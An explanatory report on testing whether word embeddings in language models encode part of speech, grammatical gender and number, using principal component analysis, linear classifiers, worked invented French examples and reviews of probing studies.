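# Principal component analysis of word embeddings as evidence that language models encode parts of speech, gender and number

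## Words as vectors, and the grammatical categories in question

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word in a language model. Such models do arithmetic, so a translation system or a chatbot first has to replace each word of a sentence with its vector. The numbers start out random, and training gradually adjusts them until the model does better at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Nobody has to label "table" as a noun, or the French word "table" as feminine. Yet when researchers reduce the vectors to two or three dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, nouns, verbs and adjectives often separate on the plot. Simple classifiers can often predict from a noun's vector whether the noun is masculine or feminine, singular or plural. What these results show about grammar inside a language model depends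 a good deal on which vectors the researchers used and what they mean by "encode".

### A table with one row per word

The simplest way to store embeddings is in a table with one row of $d$ numbers for each word in the model's fixed vocabulary $V$. Kann (2019), in *Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings*, writes this as a map $e: V \to \mathbb{R}^d$ from each word to a vector of $d$ real numbers. The table used in *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) has about 400,000 words with 300 numbers each, or 120 million numbers in all. Musil (2019), in *Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA*, used Czech tables of 25,000 word forms with 512 numbers each.

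A single column of such a table has no fixed meaning. Musil points out that training starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same experiment can give completely different tables. Training also usually ignores spelling. Word2vec, a widely used method that Google researchers released in 2013, starts with "table" and "tables" as two unrelated row numbers. Kann notes that word2vec therefore has no access to the *-a* that often ends Spanish feminine nouns, so any trace of gender in its vectors must come from nearby words.

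These are *static* embeddings, meaning that a word has the same vector wherever it appears, even if it has several meanings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "bank", where one row has to represent both the place that keeps money and the side of a river. Some French words also change gender with meaning. "Livre" is masculine when it means a book and feminine when it means a pound, but a static table has one row for both.

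A *contextual* embedding is a vector that the model computes for one occurrence of a word, using that word and the words around it. "Bank" gets a different vector next to "withdraw" than next to "swimmer". Current language models contain both static and contextual embeddings. They begin with a static input table, whose rows stand for word pieces (a common word is usually one piece, a rare one several). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes every vector using the neighbouring ones.

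The difference between static and contextual embeddings matters when testing for grammatical information. Suppose a classifier correctly predicts "feminine" from the contextual embedding of "table" in "la table ronde" (the round table). That information may belong to the noun, or it may come from the article "la" or, in a model that processes the whole sentence at once, from the adjective "ronde". Neighbouring words can't affect a static embedding of "table" during the test, although the text that shaped it in training often included "la table".

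### Which vectors researchers have examined

According to Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, the practice of training classifiers to find grammar in vectors goes back to about 2015. It began with static embeddings and soon spread to the internal states of translation systems and to vectors for whole sentences. The objects that come up most often in work on word categories are these:

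| Object | One vector stands for | Training task |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec, GloVe (static) | a word | predict neighbouring words, or fit counts of how often words occur together |
| word table of a translation model | a word of the source or target language | translate sentences |
| word table of a sentiment model | a word | judge whether a text is positive or negative |
| input table of a language model | a word or word piece | predict a missing or the next piece |
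| inner layers of BERT, GPT-2 and later models | one occurrence of a word or word piece | the same prediction task |

Musil compared word2vec with three translation models and a sentiment model, all for Czech. Kann trained word2vec on nine languages. In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (2022), Amini, Pimentel and colleagues studied contextual embeddings of Spanish nouns in BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. These language models date from 2018 and 2019 and are much smaller than today's.

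A finding about one of these objects may not hold for another, mainly because they are trained on different tasks. A model that translates into French has to pick "le" or "la" every time it produces a noun with a definite article. A model that translates from French into English can mostly ignore the distinction, since both become "the". A model that classifies French film reviews as good or bad needs it even less. All three have a table of French words, but there is no reason to expect the same arrangement in each. Similarly, a clear result for word2vec doesn't establish how the input table of a current chatbot is arranged, so that table has to be measured separately.

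### Part of speech, gender and number

A part of speech is a class of words that can fill the same places in a sentence. In "the old table wobbles", "the" is an article, "old" an adjective, "table" a noun and "wobbles" a verb. Replacing "table" with "chair" keeps the sentence grammatical, but replacing it with "wobbles" does not. Many written forms belong to more than one class. French "ferme" is a noun in "la ferme" (the farm), an adjective in "une voix ferme" (a firm voice) and a verb in "il ferme la porte" (he closes the door). Here again, a static embedding table has a single row for all three uses.

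Gender and number both depend on *agreement*, in which one word takes its form from a property of another. Michel (2016), in *Le genre grammatical, entre motivation et figement*, illustrates it with "la table ronde" and, in a following sentence, "elle est ronde" (it is round, literally "she is round"). "Tabouret" (stool) is masculine, so a round stool is "le tabouret rond", and the following sentence becomes "il est rond". The article, adjective and pronoun all change only because the noun is different.

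Linguists define grammatical gender by agreement. Corbett, in *Number of Genders*, a chapter of the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, counts a language as having gender only if different nouns require different forms in *other* words. Kanuri, a language of Nigeria, has different words for "boy" and "girl" but no gender, because nothing else in the sentence changes with them. A noun's ending does not determine its gender either. Russian "djadja" (uncle) has the *-a* typical of feminine nouns but takes masculine agreement. By this standard French has two genders, while English has gender only in its pronouns ("he", "she", "it"), which is unusual. Somewhat more than half of the 256 languages in Corbett's sample have no gender.

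The names "masculine" and "feminine" make grammatical gender easy to confuse with sex. A word has *male or female meaning* if it refers to men or to women, like "king" and "queen". English has many such words, but its nouns have no grammatical gender. A grammatical gender is a class of nouns. Kibort and Corbett, in *Gender*, list three reasons a noun can be feminine: it denotes females, its form groups it with nouns that do, or it is assigned to the class arbitrarily. French "reine" (queen) is feminine because of its meaning. A table isn't female, so French "table" is feminine either because of its form or arbitrarily. As evidence that gender can be arbitrary, Kann points out that nouns for the same object can have different genders in different languages. The word for "key" is feminine in Spanish ("la llave") and masculine in German ("der Schlüssel"), as is the word for "moon", while the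 word for "fork" is masculine in Spanish and feminine in German.

Even for people and animals, a noun's grammatical gender can differ from the sex of the person or animal it refers to. "Une personne", "une victime" and "une sentinelle" (a sentry) stay feminine when they refer to a man, and "un individu" stays masculine when it refers to a woman. *Appellations de personnes à genre grammatical fixe*, a guide from Quebec's French-language office (OQLF), lists about thirty such nouns. A male giraffe is "une girafe mâle", with a feminine article (à Beckett, 2012, *French gender*).

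In pairs such as "facteur" and "factrice" (postman, postwoman), the gender of the noun follows the sex of the person. The words in such pairs can also differ in other ways, which makes them less suited to experiments than they seem. Michel found in French dictionaries that "couturier" tends to mean someone who designs and directs, and "couturière" someone who sews to order. The difference between their vectors may therefore combine grammatical gender, female meaning and social rank.

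The labels that researchers use make it harder to separate meaning from agreement. Universal Dependencies' *Gender*, part of a project that annotates text in many languages with a common set of labels, states that nouns for female persons are feminine and that other nouns may be feminine "without any relation to sex". This is correct as grammar, but it gives the French nouns "reine" (queen) and "table" the same label. A classifier that does well on the label as a whole could be relying on female meaning for nouns like "reine" and on agreement for nouns like "table".

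Number is simpler, and marks whether a noun refers to one thing or more than one. Kibort and Corbett, in *Number*, give the examples "cat" and "cats", French "cheval" and "chevaux" ("horse" and "horses"), and, for agreement, "this cat" and "these cats". In spoken French, "livre" and "livres" sound alike, so a listener has to get the number from "le" or "les". A model that works on written text also has the *-s*, or at least a separate embedding row for each form. "Sheep" has only one row, so its number shows in the neighbouring words, as in "this sheep has" and "these sheep have". Some nouns have only one number, such as "trousers" (plural) and "health" (singular).

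Speakers choose a noun's number but mostly not its gender. In French, "chat" (cat) and "chats" are two forms of the same word, so a researcher can compare their vectors. "Table" has no masculine form to compare it with. For this reason, Amini and colleagues restricted their experiments on gender to nouns for people and animals. In Spanish, "programador" (programmer) can become "programadora", but changing the gender of "puente" (bridge, masculine) would require a different word with a different meaning.

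### Three meanings of "encodes"

The claim that a model encodes gender can mean that gender is *recoverable* from its vectors, that the vectors are *organised* by gender, or that the model *uses* gender. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

A property is recoverable if a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of a vector's entries, can predict it better than a suitable baseline for words that were not among its training examples. Information can be present in a vector without being recoverable in this sense. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of what several sciences mean by "representation", gives the example of signals leaving the retina, which contain the information needed to tell a cat from a cup, but not in a form that a weighted sum could pick out.

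A property organises the vectors if it accounts for much of the variation among them. If part of speech did so, for example, someone who had never heard of nouns and verbs would still notice two clouds of points. The model uses a property if changing only that property in the vector would change the model's output.

A property can be recoverable from data without accounting for much of the variation, and it can account for most of the variation without being used. A supermarket could keep a table with one row per household and one column per product, where each entry is the quantity the household bought last year. The cat litter column would show almost perfectly which households have a cat, but cat ownership would account for hardly any of the variation in the table. Most of the variation would come from household size, since a family of six buys more of nearly everything than a person living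 alone. If the shop sent a voucher to every household that bought more than ten packets of coffee, its rule would not use household size, because a family that had another child but bought the same amount of coffee would get the same voucher. A property can also be used without accounting for much of the variation, as cat ownership would be if the shop sent out cat-food vouchers based on the litter column.

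Both gaps appear in work on language models. On the gap between recoverable and organised information, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Decodability* that a high classifier score shows that information is available, "not how much it shapes the representation". Musil calls it "a stronger result" when the structure of the space itself follows the categories, and he takes strong organisation as a sign that the information matters for the model's task. That is a sensible guess, because training is unlikely to devote most of a table's variation to something useless, but it fails in cases like the coffee vouchers.

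The gap between what can be recovered from a model's vectors and what the model uses has had more attention. Belinkov attributes it to the procedure, in which researchers train the classifier on the vectors of an already trained model, without involving the task the model was built for. A good score therefore shows what information the vectors contain, but not whether the model uses it. The information may simply be "leftover" from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the inner workings of AI models, puts it. For this reason, Harding (2023), as summarised in *Representation in large language models* (2025), treats information and use as separate conditions for saying that a model represents something.

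A model that correctly writes the French phrase "la table ronde" may have taken the gender from its input vector for "table", where a classifier can find it. But the article "la" comes before "ronde" and would be enough on its own to choose the right ending. To find out which of the two the model relies on, someone has to intervene by changing the vector for "table" and seeing whether "ronde" becomes "rond". Even then, Amini and colleagues caution, it is often impossible to make sure that the change has altered only the gender.

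## How principal component analysis and linear classifiers read a table of embeddings

PCA helps show whether a property organises a table of embeddings, while a linear classifier helps show whether the property can be recovered from the table. The two methods can give opposite results for the same table, and simple arithmetic shows when this happens.

### Principal component analysis step by step

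This invented table has four French words, each with an embedding of two numbers. The last two columns hold the result of the calculation. The calculation is the same for a table with thousands of rows.

| Word | Column 1 | Column 2 | Score on component 1 | Score on component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| table (feminine noun) | 9 | 7 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| livre (masculine noun) | 7 | 9 | 4.2 | −1.4 |
| ronde (feminine adjective) | 3 | 1 | −4.2 | 1.4 |
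| rond (masculine adjective) | 1 | 3 | −4.2 | −1.4 |

PCA starts by subtracting the mean of each column. Both columns average 5, so "table" becomes (4, 2), "livre" (2, 4), "ronde" (−2, −4) and "rond" (−4, −2). The points are now centred at zero, and only the differences between words remain.

Next comes the covariance matrix $S$, which records how much each column varies and how far the columns vary together. If $x_i$ is the centred vector of word $i$ and $n$ is the number of words, then

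$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top=\begin{pmatrix}10&8\\8&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column has a variance of 10. The 8 means that a word with a high number in one column tends to have a high number in the other. (Most software divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which changes neither the directions nor the shares below.)

The variance of the words along a direction $a$ of length one is $a^\top S a$. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show that the first component, the direction with the largest variance, satisfies $Sa=\lambda a$. Such a direction is an *eigenvector* of $S$, and its *eigenvalue* $\lambda$ is the variance along it. The second component is the direction with the most variance among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. Here the first component is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, with variance 18, and the second is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with variance 2.

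PCA computes a word's *score* on a component by multiplying the word's centred vector by the component, entry by entry, and adding up the products. For "table" and the first component, this gives $(4+2)/\sqrt2\approx4.2$. A two-dimensional PCA plot positions each word by its scores on two components, normally the first two.

The last quantity is the share of variance explained. The eigenvalues always add up to the total variance of the columns (here $18+2=10+10$), so component $k$ accounts for the share

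$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_d}.$$

The first component accounts for 90% of the variance and the second for 10%. In this table, the first component separates nouns from adjectives and the second separates feminine from masculine, although the calculation used no labels. Neither original column alone separates the genders. In column 1, for instance, the feminine words have the values 9 and 3 and the masculine words have 7 and 1.

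Jolliffe and Cadima explain that no other plane keeps the points closer, in total squared distance, to their positions in the full space, which makes the plot the best flat picture by one common standard. Flattening can shorten the distance between two points but never lengthen it, so words that are far apart on the plot are also far apart in the full space, but words that coincide on the plot may be far apart along the directions it drops.

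### How much of a real table the plot shows

Jolliffe and Cadima illustrate PCA with nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth from early mammals. The first two components account for 78.8% and 16.7% of the variance, so a two-dimensional plot of them leaves out less than 5%. One compact cluster of teeth in the plot seems to belong to a single species.

Tables of word embeddings are much harder to reduce to a few components. Hollis and Westbury (2016), in *The principals of meaning*, applied PCA to word2vec vectors of 300 numbers for 12,344 English words, and needed 254 components to reach 95% of the variance. When they shuffled the numbers within each word's vector, which destroys any relation between the columns, they needed 280, so the real table had little redundancy. *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?* (2026) reports similar figures for single parts of speech in a table of 300 columns.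 Among words that occurred 100 to 1,000 times in the training text, every part of speech needed between 192 and 204 components to reach 90% of its variance.

The leading components of such a table can therefore stand out while accounting for only a small part of the variance. If 300 components shared the variance equally, each would account for 0.33%. A component with 3% would have nine times that share, and a plot of it would still omit the other 97%.

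Shares of explained variance are hard to compare across studies because they also depend on choices made before the PCA, such as the number of words. After centring, $n$ words can vary in at most $n-1$ directions, so 49 components account for all the variance among 50 words even if each vector has 4,000 numbers. A plot of a few hand-picked words can therefore have a high share of explained variance simply because it includes so few words. *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?* avoids a related problem by drawing the same number of words from each part of speech before counting components.

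Another choice is whether to divide each column by its standard deviation. Otherwise, a column that varies much more than the others can dominate the first component. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied this scaling to the inner layers of language models, where a few "rogue dimensions" have far larger variances than the rest. Results also depend on the layer. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) counted the components needed for 50%, 70% and 90% of the variance at several depths of recent models, and found opposite trends in the middle layers of two groups of models, with GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia in one and BERT, Gemma and Llama in the other.

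### Why signs are arbitrary and runs comparable

If a direction $a$ satisfies $Sa=\lambda a$, then so does $-a$. Both describe the same line, and which one the software returns is more or less arbitrary. If a plot shows nouns on the left and verbs on the right, it matters that they are on opposite sides, but not which side each is on. Musil trained the same Czech translation model three times, and in the third run the first component was reversed but the structure was otherwise the same.

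A worse problem with raw columns is that word2vec's training does not favor any one orientation of the vectors. Word2vec uses two tables during training, one for words and one for the words around them, and its training objective depends only on the products of vectors from the two. Rotating both tables in the same way leaves every product unchanged. *Understand Functionality and Dimensionality of Vector Embeddings* (2018) gives an example in which two word2vec runs, on the same text and with the same settings, produced vectors that looked unrelated, although one set was approximately a rotation of the other.

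PCA undoes such a rotation. Suppose the first run gives a centred table $X$ and the second gives $XQ$, where $Q$ is a rotation. The covariance matrix of the second table is $Q^\top SQ$, so each component $a$ of the first table becomes $Q^\top a$ in the second. The scores are then

$$(XQ)(Q^\top a)=Xa,$$

which are the scores from the first run. Column 17 of one run has nothing to do with column 17 of another, but component 1 can be compared with component 1, apart from its sign.

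Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, tested this on two models that he trained on the Russian Wikipedia with fastText, a relative of word2vec that also uses pieces of words. For each component he collected the 50 words with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, and counted how many the two models had in common. The overlap was large for the early components, much larger than for the raw columns, and these components appeared in almost the same order in both models. The overlap broke down for later components because their variances are nearly equal. When two components have equal variances, any two perpendicular directions in their plane can serve as the components. A pattern on component 3 may therefore reappear in the next run, but one on component 80 probably won't.

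The objectives of word2vec and GloVe do not by themselves guarantee that principal components are comparable between training runs. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) shows that these objectives stay the same under any invertible linear change of the word table, as long as the other table changes to compensate. For example, multiplying the first column of the word table by 100 and dividing the first column of the other table by 100 leaves all the products unchanged, but the first component of the word table then points almost exactly along that column. The evidence that components are comparable comes from experiments like Zobnin's and Musil's, in which separate runs ended up close to rotations of each other.

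Multiplying a column by 100 does not, in principle, change what a linear classifier can predict, since the classifier can give that column a hundredth of the weight. Recoverability is therefore less sensitive to column scale than the order of the principal components is. Dividing columns by their standard deviations makes the components depend on the arbitrary choice of columns, so two runs that differ only by a rotation may have different components.

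### Tying a component to a category

A component has no name attached. To find out whether it has to do with verbs, Musil makes a list with a 1 for every word that is a verb and a 0 for every other word, and computes the correlation between this list and the words' scores. If a share $p$ of the words are verbs, and $\bar z_1$ and $\bar z_0$ are the mean scores of verbs and of other words, the correlation is

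$$r=\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\frac{\bar z_1-\bar z_0}{\sqrt{\lambda}}.$$

The correlation is zero if verbs and all other words have the same mean score, and 1 or −1 if every verb has one score and every other word has another. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so the sign of a single correlation is too. But if nouns correlate positively with a component and verbs negatively, they lie towards opposite ends of it.

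In the invented French table, "feminine" has a correlation of 0.32 with column 1, −0.32 with column 2 and exactly 1 with the second component. PCA has combined the gender information spread across the columns into one component. Hollis and Westbury, whose work inspired Musil's method, saw the same effect with ratings of how concrete a word's meaning is. These ratings correlated reliably with 238 of the 300 raw columns, but the strongest correlation was only 0.39. After PCA, they correlated reliably with only 23 components, and their correlation with the second component was 0.64.

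In a table with thousands of words, a component can correlate reliably with a property even when the correlation is very weak. When Hollis and Westbury shuffled their vectors and repeated the PCA, four components still passed a strict significance test for concreteness, with correlations below 0.05. The size of a correlation is therefore more informative than its significance, and its square can be interpreted directly by splitting the variance into two parts.

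### When a category leads

Take the scores $z_i$ of all words along some direction, with overall mean $\bar z$, and divide the words into categories. If $\bar z_g$ is the mean of the category that word $i$ belongs to, then

$$z_i-\bar z=(z_i-\bar z_g)+(\bar z_g-\bar z).$$

The first bracket is the word's distance from the mean of its own category, and the second is the distance of that mean from the overall mean. Squaring both sides and averaging over all words gives the average of each squared bracket plus a term for their product. The product term is zero, because within any category the second bracket is constant and the first adds up to zero. Hence

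$$\text{total variance}=\text{variance within categories}+\text{variance between categories}.$$

For two categories with shares $p$ and $1-p$, whose means $m_1$ and $m_0$ lie a distance $d$ apart, the overall mean is $pm_1+(1-p)m_0$. The first category's mean is $(1-p)d$ away from it and the second's is $pd$ away. The variance between them is therefore

$$p\,(1-p)^2d^2+(1-p)\,p^2d^2=p(1-p)\,d^2.$$

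The same result holds for whole vectors, with $d$ as the distance between the mean vectors, because squared distances add up over perpendicular directions.

PCA has no labels, so it uses only the total variance and can't distinguish variance between categories from variance within them. A category becomes the first component if $p(1-p)d^2$ is large enough to give its direction more variance than any other. How large it must be depends on how much the words vary in other directions. If the words within each category varied equally in every direction, even a small gap between the means would be enough, given enough words. But real words also vary in topic, style and much else, and far more along some directions than others.

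The variance also depends on the size of the category through the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for two equal groups. For a category that contains one word in a thousand, as articles might, the factor is about 0.001, so the same gap contributes about 250 times less variance.

The square of the correlation $r$ is the share of the variance along a component that lies between categories, so $r$ can be low for a small category even when the component separates it well from other words. If one word in a thousand were an article and the articles lay six standard deviations from the other words along some component, the two groups would hardly overlap, yet $r$ would be only 0.19. It therefore helps to look at the distribution of scores as well, and Musil plots a histogram of each part of speech along the component.

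With more than two categories, the variance between them can occupy several directions, but always fewer than the number of categories. The means of three categories, for example, lie in a plane. The variance between ten parts of speech can occupy at most nine of the hundreds of directions in an embedding table.

### A category that the plot misses

Suppose words vary along three uncorrelated axes. The first is topic, say from cooking to law, and has a variance of 16. On the second axis, nouns lie at 3 and adjectives at −3. On the third, feminine words lie at 1 and masculine words at −1, with no noise. All groups are equal in size and have the same mix of topics.

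Half the words are nouns and the gap between nouns and adjectives is 6, so that axis has a variance of $0.25\times36=9$. The gap between the genders is 2, which gives $0.25\times4=1$. The total is 26. In a real table these axes would run at odd angles to the columns, but PCA would find them anyway because their variances differ:

| Component | Property | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | topic | 16 | 61.5% |
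| 2 | noun or adjective | 9 | 34.6% |
| 3 | gender | 1 | 3.8% |

The first two components account for 25/26 of the variance, or 96%, which is a larger share than in the plot of the fossil teeth. Plotting them gives two horizontal bands, one of nouns and one of adjectives. Feminine and masculine words are mixed evenly throughout both bands, so the plot doesn't reveal gender, but the table could still contain information about it in the remaining 4% of the variance.

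Yet a linear classifier could recover gender without error. It would give the third axis a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0, and output "feminine" whenever the result was positive. If the genders were at ±0.1 instead of ±1, gender's share of the variance would fall to 0.04%, but the classifier would still be right every time.

Noise along the gender axis does affect the classifier. If the genders stayed at ±1 but each word also had random noise along that axis with a standard deviation of 1, the variance along the axis would double and its share of the total variance would rise, but the best classifier's accuracy would fall to 84%. This is because PCA ranks directions by their total spread, while a classifier's accuracy depends on how far apart the groups are relative to the spread within them.

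In this example, a plot of the third component would show the genders. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports a trained model in which later components also reveal structure. Each token in that model combines parts from five separate factors, and successive pairs of components, up to the eleventh and twelfth, group the tokens by different parts. In a table of natural-language embeddings, gender might be spread over dozens of late components with nearly equal variances, and no single plot would show it.

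PCA assumes that directions with large variance contain important structure. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, calls this assumption strong and sometimes incorrect. PCA also assumes that the components are perpendicular. Shlens compares this to exploring a town by driving down its longest road and then turning only at right angles, which works badly if the roads meet at other angles. If the directions for part of speech and gender are not perpendicular, the components can't line up with both, though related methods such as independent component analysis can.

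### Four ways to draw the line

A linear classifier gives each word the score $s=w\cdot x+b$, where $x$ is the word's vector, $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant. It assigns the word to one category if $s$ is positive and to the other if $s$ is negative. Common methods differ in how they choose $w$ from labelled words.

The simplest choice is the difference of class means, $w=m_1-m_0$, with the boundary halfway between the two means. Houghton and colleagues use it to define the direction that separates nouns from verbs. It is easy to compute and interpret, but it ignores noise. Suppose the two genders in the example above also differed slightly in topic, averaging 0.5 and −0.5 on the topic axis. The difference of means would then be 2 on the gender axis and 1 on the topic axis. Topics vary so much that even this smaller weight would obscure the gender difference, and accuracy would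 drop from 100% to about 73% (if topics follow a bell curve).

Linear discriminant analysis corrects for this by using $w=W^{-1}(m_1-m_0)$, where $W$ is the covariance matrix within categories. This gives less weight to directions in which words of the same category vary a lot, so in the example topic would get almost no weight. The formula requires some noise in every direction, but a tiny amount on the gender axis is enough.

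Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and finds the weights that make the correct labels of the training words as probable as possible. A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest empty margin on either side, with a penalty for words that fall on the wrong side when the categories overlap. Neither method requires assumptions about the shape of the two clouds, and words close to the boundary influence both methods more than words far from it.

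All four draw a flat boundary, so they can miss a category that needs a curved one. Orzechowska and Baayen (2026), in *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics*, therefore treat their results from linear discriminant analysis as a lower bound on what Polish embeddings contain. Musil's classifier, by contrast, can draw curved boundaries because it has a hidden layer of 100 units between the vector and the answer. Its high scores for part of speech therefore do not establish that a linear classifier could recover the information.

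### Held-out words and the majority baseline

A classifier's accuracy on the words it was trained on is very weak evidence that embeddings encode a property. With 300 numbers per word, a linear classifier can fit any labels for almost any set of up to 301 words. If a researcher assigned genders to 300 nouns by coin toss, the classifier could reach 100% accuracy on those nouns but would be right only about half the time on new ones.

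The remedy is to test on words held out of training. Musil randomly divides the vocabulary into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. Orzechowska and Baayen leave out only one word form at a time.

Even then the held-out words may not be entirely new. Orzechowska and Baayen's main table has 7,997 forms of only 418 dictionary words, an average of 19 each. When the researchers leave out one form, other forms of the same word remain in the training set. This is harmless for a property like case, which changes from form to form. But a noun has the same gender in all its forms, so a classifier could get the gender right just by placing the new form near the others. A stricter test would hold out all forms of a noun together.

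The *majority baseline* is the accuracy of always guessing the most common category. If 60 of 100 test nouns are masculine, answering "masculine" every time scores 60%. A score of 63% on these nouns is almost no evidence that the classifier has learned gender, especially since chance alone moves a score on 100 words by about five points either way. The same score on ten equally common parts of speech would be strong evidence of learning, because the baseline there is 10%. Researchers can also balance the categories, so that the baseline for two of them is 50%, or shuffle the labels and repeat the procedure. Control tasks give each word a fixed random label to measure how much the classifier could have memorised.

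Houghton and colleagues did the first two in an experiment that resembles the gender example. They took 78 English word forms that occur as both nouns and verbs, such as "walk", and collected the contextual embeddings of each from six language models. The general difference between nouns and verbs accounted for only 1% to 3% of the variation, while the identity of the word accounted for 19% to 38% and the particular context for more than half. They then removed the general noun–verb direction from every vector and trained a logistic regression for each word separately. The regressions still separated noun uses from verb uses with accuracies of 90% and 94% in the largest model of each of the two families they studied, compared with 50% or 51% with shuffled labels.

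So the classifiers could recover a category that accounted for very little of the variance, even after the researchers had deleted its most obvious direction. But the vectors were contextual, so some of the information may have come from neighbouring words. Each word also had its own classifier, so the result does not show that one remaining direction works for all the words.

A classifier's weights also define a direction, so the two methods can be compared directly. In *Geometric Probing of Word Vectors*, Babazhanova, Tezekbayev and Assylbekov (2021) trained linear support vector machines to predict part of speech from word2vec-type vectors of 200 numbers, deleted the directions the classifiers had used, and trained again, until no linear classifier beat the majority baseline. They did the same for named entities (people, places and organisations). More of the table's leading components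 were closest to a part-of-speech direction than to a named-entity direction, and both kinds of direction matched the first 20 components better than random directions did. The results for BERT were similar.

This is decent evidence that part of speech is more closely tied to the directions of large variance than named entities are. It does not isolate a small part-of-speech region of the table, because accuracy fell to the baseline only after five rounds of removing 40 directions each. Those 200 directions equal the number of dimensions in the vectors, so there may have been nothing left to classify.

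### What each method can establish

Every method in this table responds to whatever goes along with the labels, whether or not it is the category itself.

| Method | What a clear result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| PCA plot, or a component's correlation with a label | The category, or something that goes with it, accounts for much of the variation along a leading direction among the chosen words | Whether a category that does not appear is present in directions with less variance |
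| Difference of class means | The average vectors of the two categories differ, and in which direction | Whether individual words can be told apart |
| Linear discriminant analysis, logistic regression or linear support vector machine, tested on held-out words | The category is linearly recoverable, if accuracy is well above the majority baseline | How much of the variation the category accounts for, and whether the model uses it |

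## Why learning from context groups words by category

PCA can show that nouns and verbs lie far apart in a table of embeddings, and this separation comes from training. Words of the same category tend to occur near the same other words, so a model that learns to predict a word from its context, or the context from a word, ends up giving them similar vectors. This is an application of the *distributional hypothesis*, the idea that you can see the structure of a language in which words occur together. The linguist Zellig Harris set it out in 1954.

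Word2vec is a simple case. Lee (2015), in *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, gives its formula for the probability that a word and a possible neighbour really occur together in the text. If $v$ is the vector of the word and $u$ the vector of the neighbour, the probability is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v\cdot u}}.$$

Training raises $p$ for pairs from the text and lowers it for pairs drawn at random. When "la" appears next to "table", a training step adds a small multiple of $(1-p)\,u_{\text{la}}$ to the vector of "table". When a random draw pairs "table" with "il" (he, it), the step subtracts a small multiple of $p\,u_{\text{il}}$. The vector of "chaise" (chair) receives much the same updates, even if no sentence in the text mentions both a table and a chair. After millions of steps the two vectors are close, because training has moved them towards and away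 from the same vectors.

### A French example with counts

The effect can occur without a neural network. In this invented table, each number shows how often "la", "le", "de" (of) or "il" came shortly before a word in some French text. "Tabouret" means stool, and the verbs are "mange" (eats) and "dort" (sleeps).

| Words | la | le | de | il | Score on component 1 | Score on component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
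| table, chaise (feminine nouns) | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| livre, tabouret (masculine nouns) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 3.9 | −2.8 |
| mange, dort (verbs) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | −7.8 | 0 |

Each word's four counts form a vector. The first principal component of the six vectors is $(1,1,4,-4)/\sqrt{34}$. It adds the counts of the words that come before nouns, subtracts the count of the one that comes before verbs, and accounts for 85% of the variance. The second is $(1,-1,0,0)/\sqrt2$, the count of "la" minus the count of "le", and accounts for the other 15%. So PCA separates nouns from verbs and then feminine from masculine, although the table has no column for either property.

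Gender is also a single direction here. Subtracting "livre" from "table" gives $(4,-4,0,0)$, and so does subtracting "tabouret" from "chaise". A linear classifier trained only on "table" and "livre" could identify the gender of the other two nouns.

If we delete the columns for "la" and "le", every noun becomes $(8,0)$ and every verb $(0,8)$. The gender component vanishes, and no classifier could tell "table" from "livre". If we delete "de" and "il" instead, gender becomes the first component, with 75% of the variance, and the difference between nouns and verbs drops to 25%. All three cases use the same language and differ only in which neighbours we count.

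Real French has many clues to gender besides the two articles, including adjectives, pronouns and words like "ma" and "mon" (my). Experiments that delete articles from real corpora measure how much these other clues contribute. There is some reason to expect the gender pattern to survive without the articles. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) reports that geometric patterns in embeddings, though not ones for grammatical gender, withstood large changes to the co-occurrence statistics. It explains this with a model in which many words jointly produce each pattern.

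### Elman's networks

Grammatical clusters appeared in trained networks long before word2vec. For *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Elman wrote a program that combined 29 English words into 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", using templates like "human, verb of destruction, breakable object". He represented each word as 31 numbers, all 0 except for a single 1 in a position unique to that word, so the input for "woman" was no more similar to the input for "man" than to the input for "smash".

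The network received the sentences as an unbroken stream of about 27,500 words and was trained to predict each next word. At every step it computed 150 internal numbers from the current word and its own previous 150 numbers, which served as a memory of earlier words. In this report's terms, each set of 150 numbers is a contextual embedding. The exact next word was usually unpredictable, but after six passes through the text, the network's outputs were close to the true probabilities of the next words (the average cosine between the two was 0.916, where 1 is a perfect match in direction).

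Elman then averaged the internal vectors for all occurrences of each word and ran a *hierarchical cluster analysis*, which joins the closest points into groups and the closest groups into larger ones until they form a tree. The top of the tree divided verbs from nouns. Below that, verbs split by whether they need, allow or exclude a direct object, and nouns by whether they are animate. The animate nouns split into humans and animals, and the inanimate ones included groups for breakable and edible things. The network had no access to the words' meanings, and "glass" and "plate" were grouped together because the templates put both after "smash".

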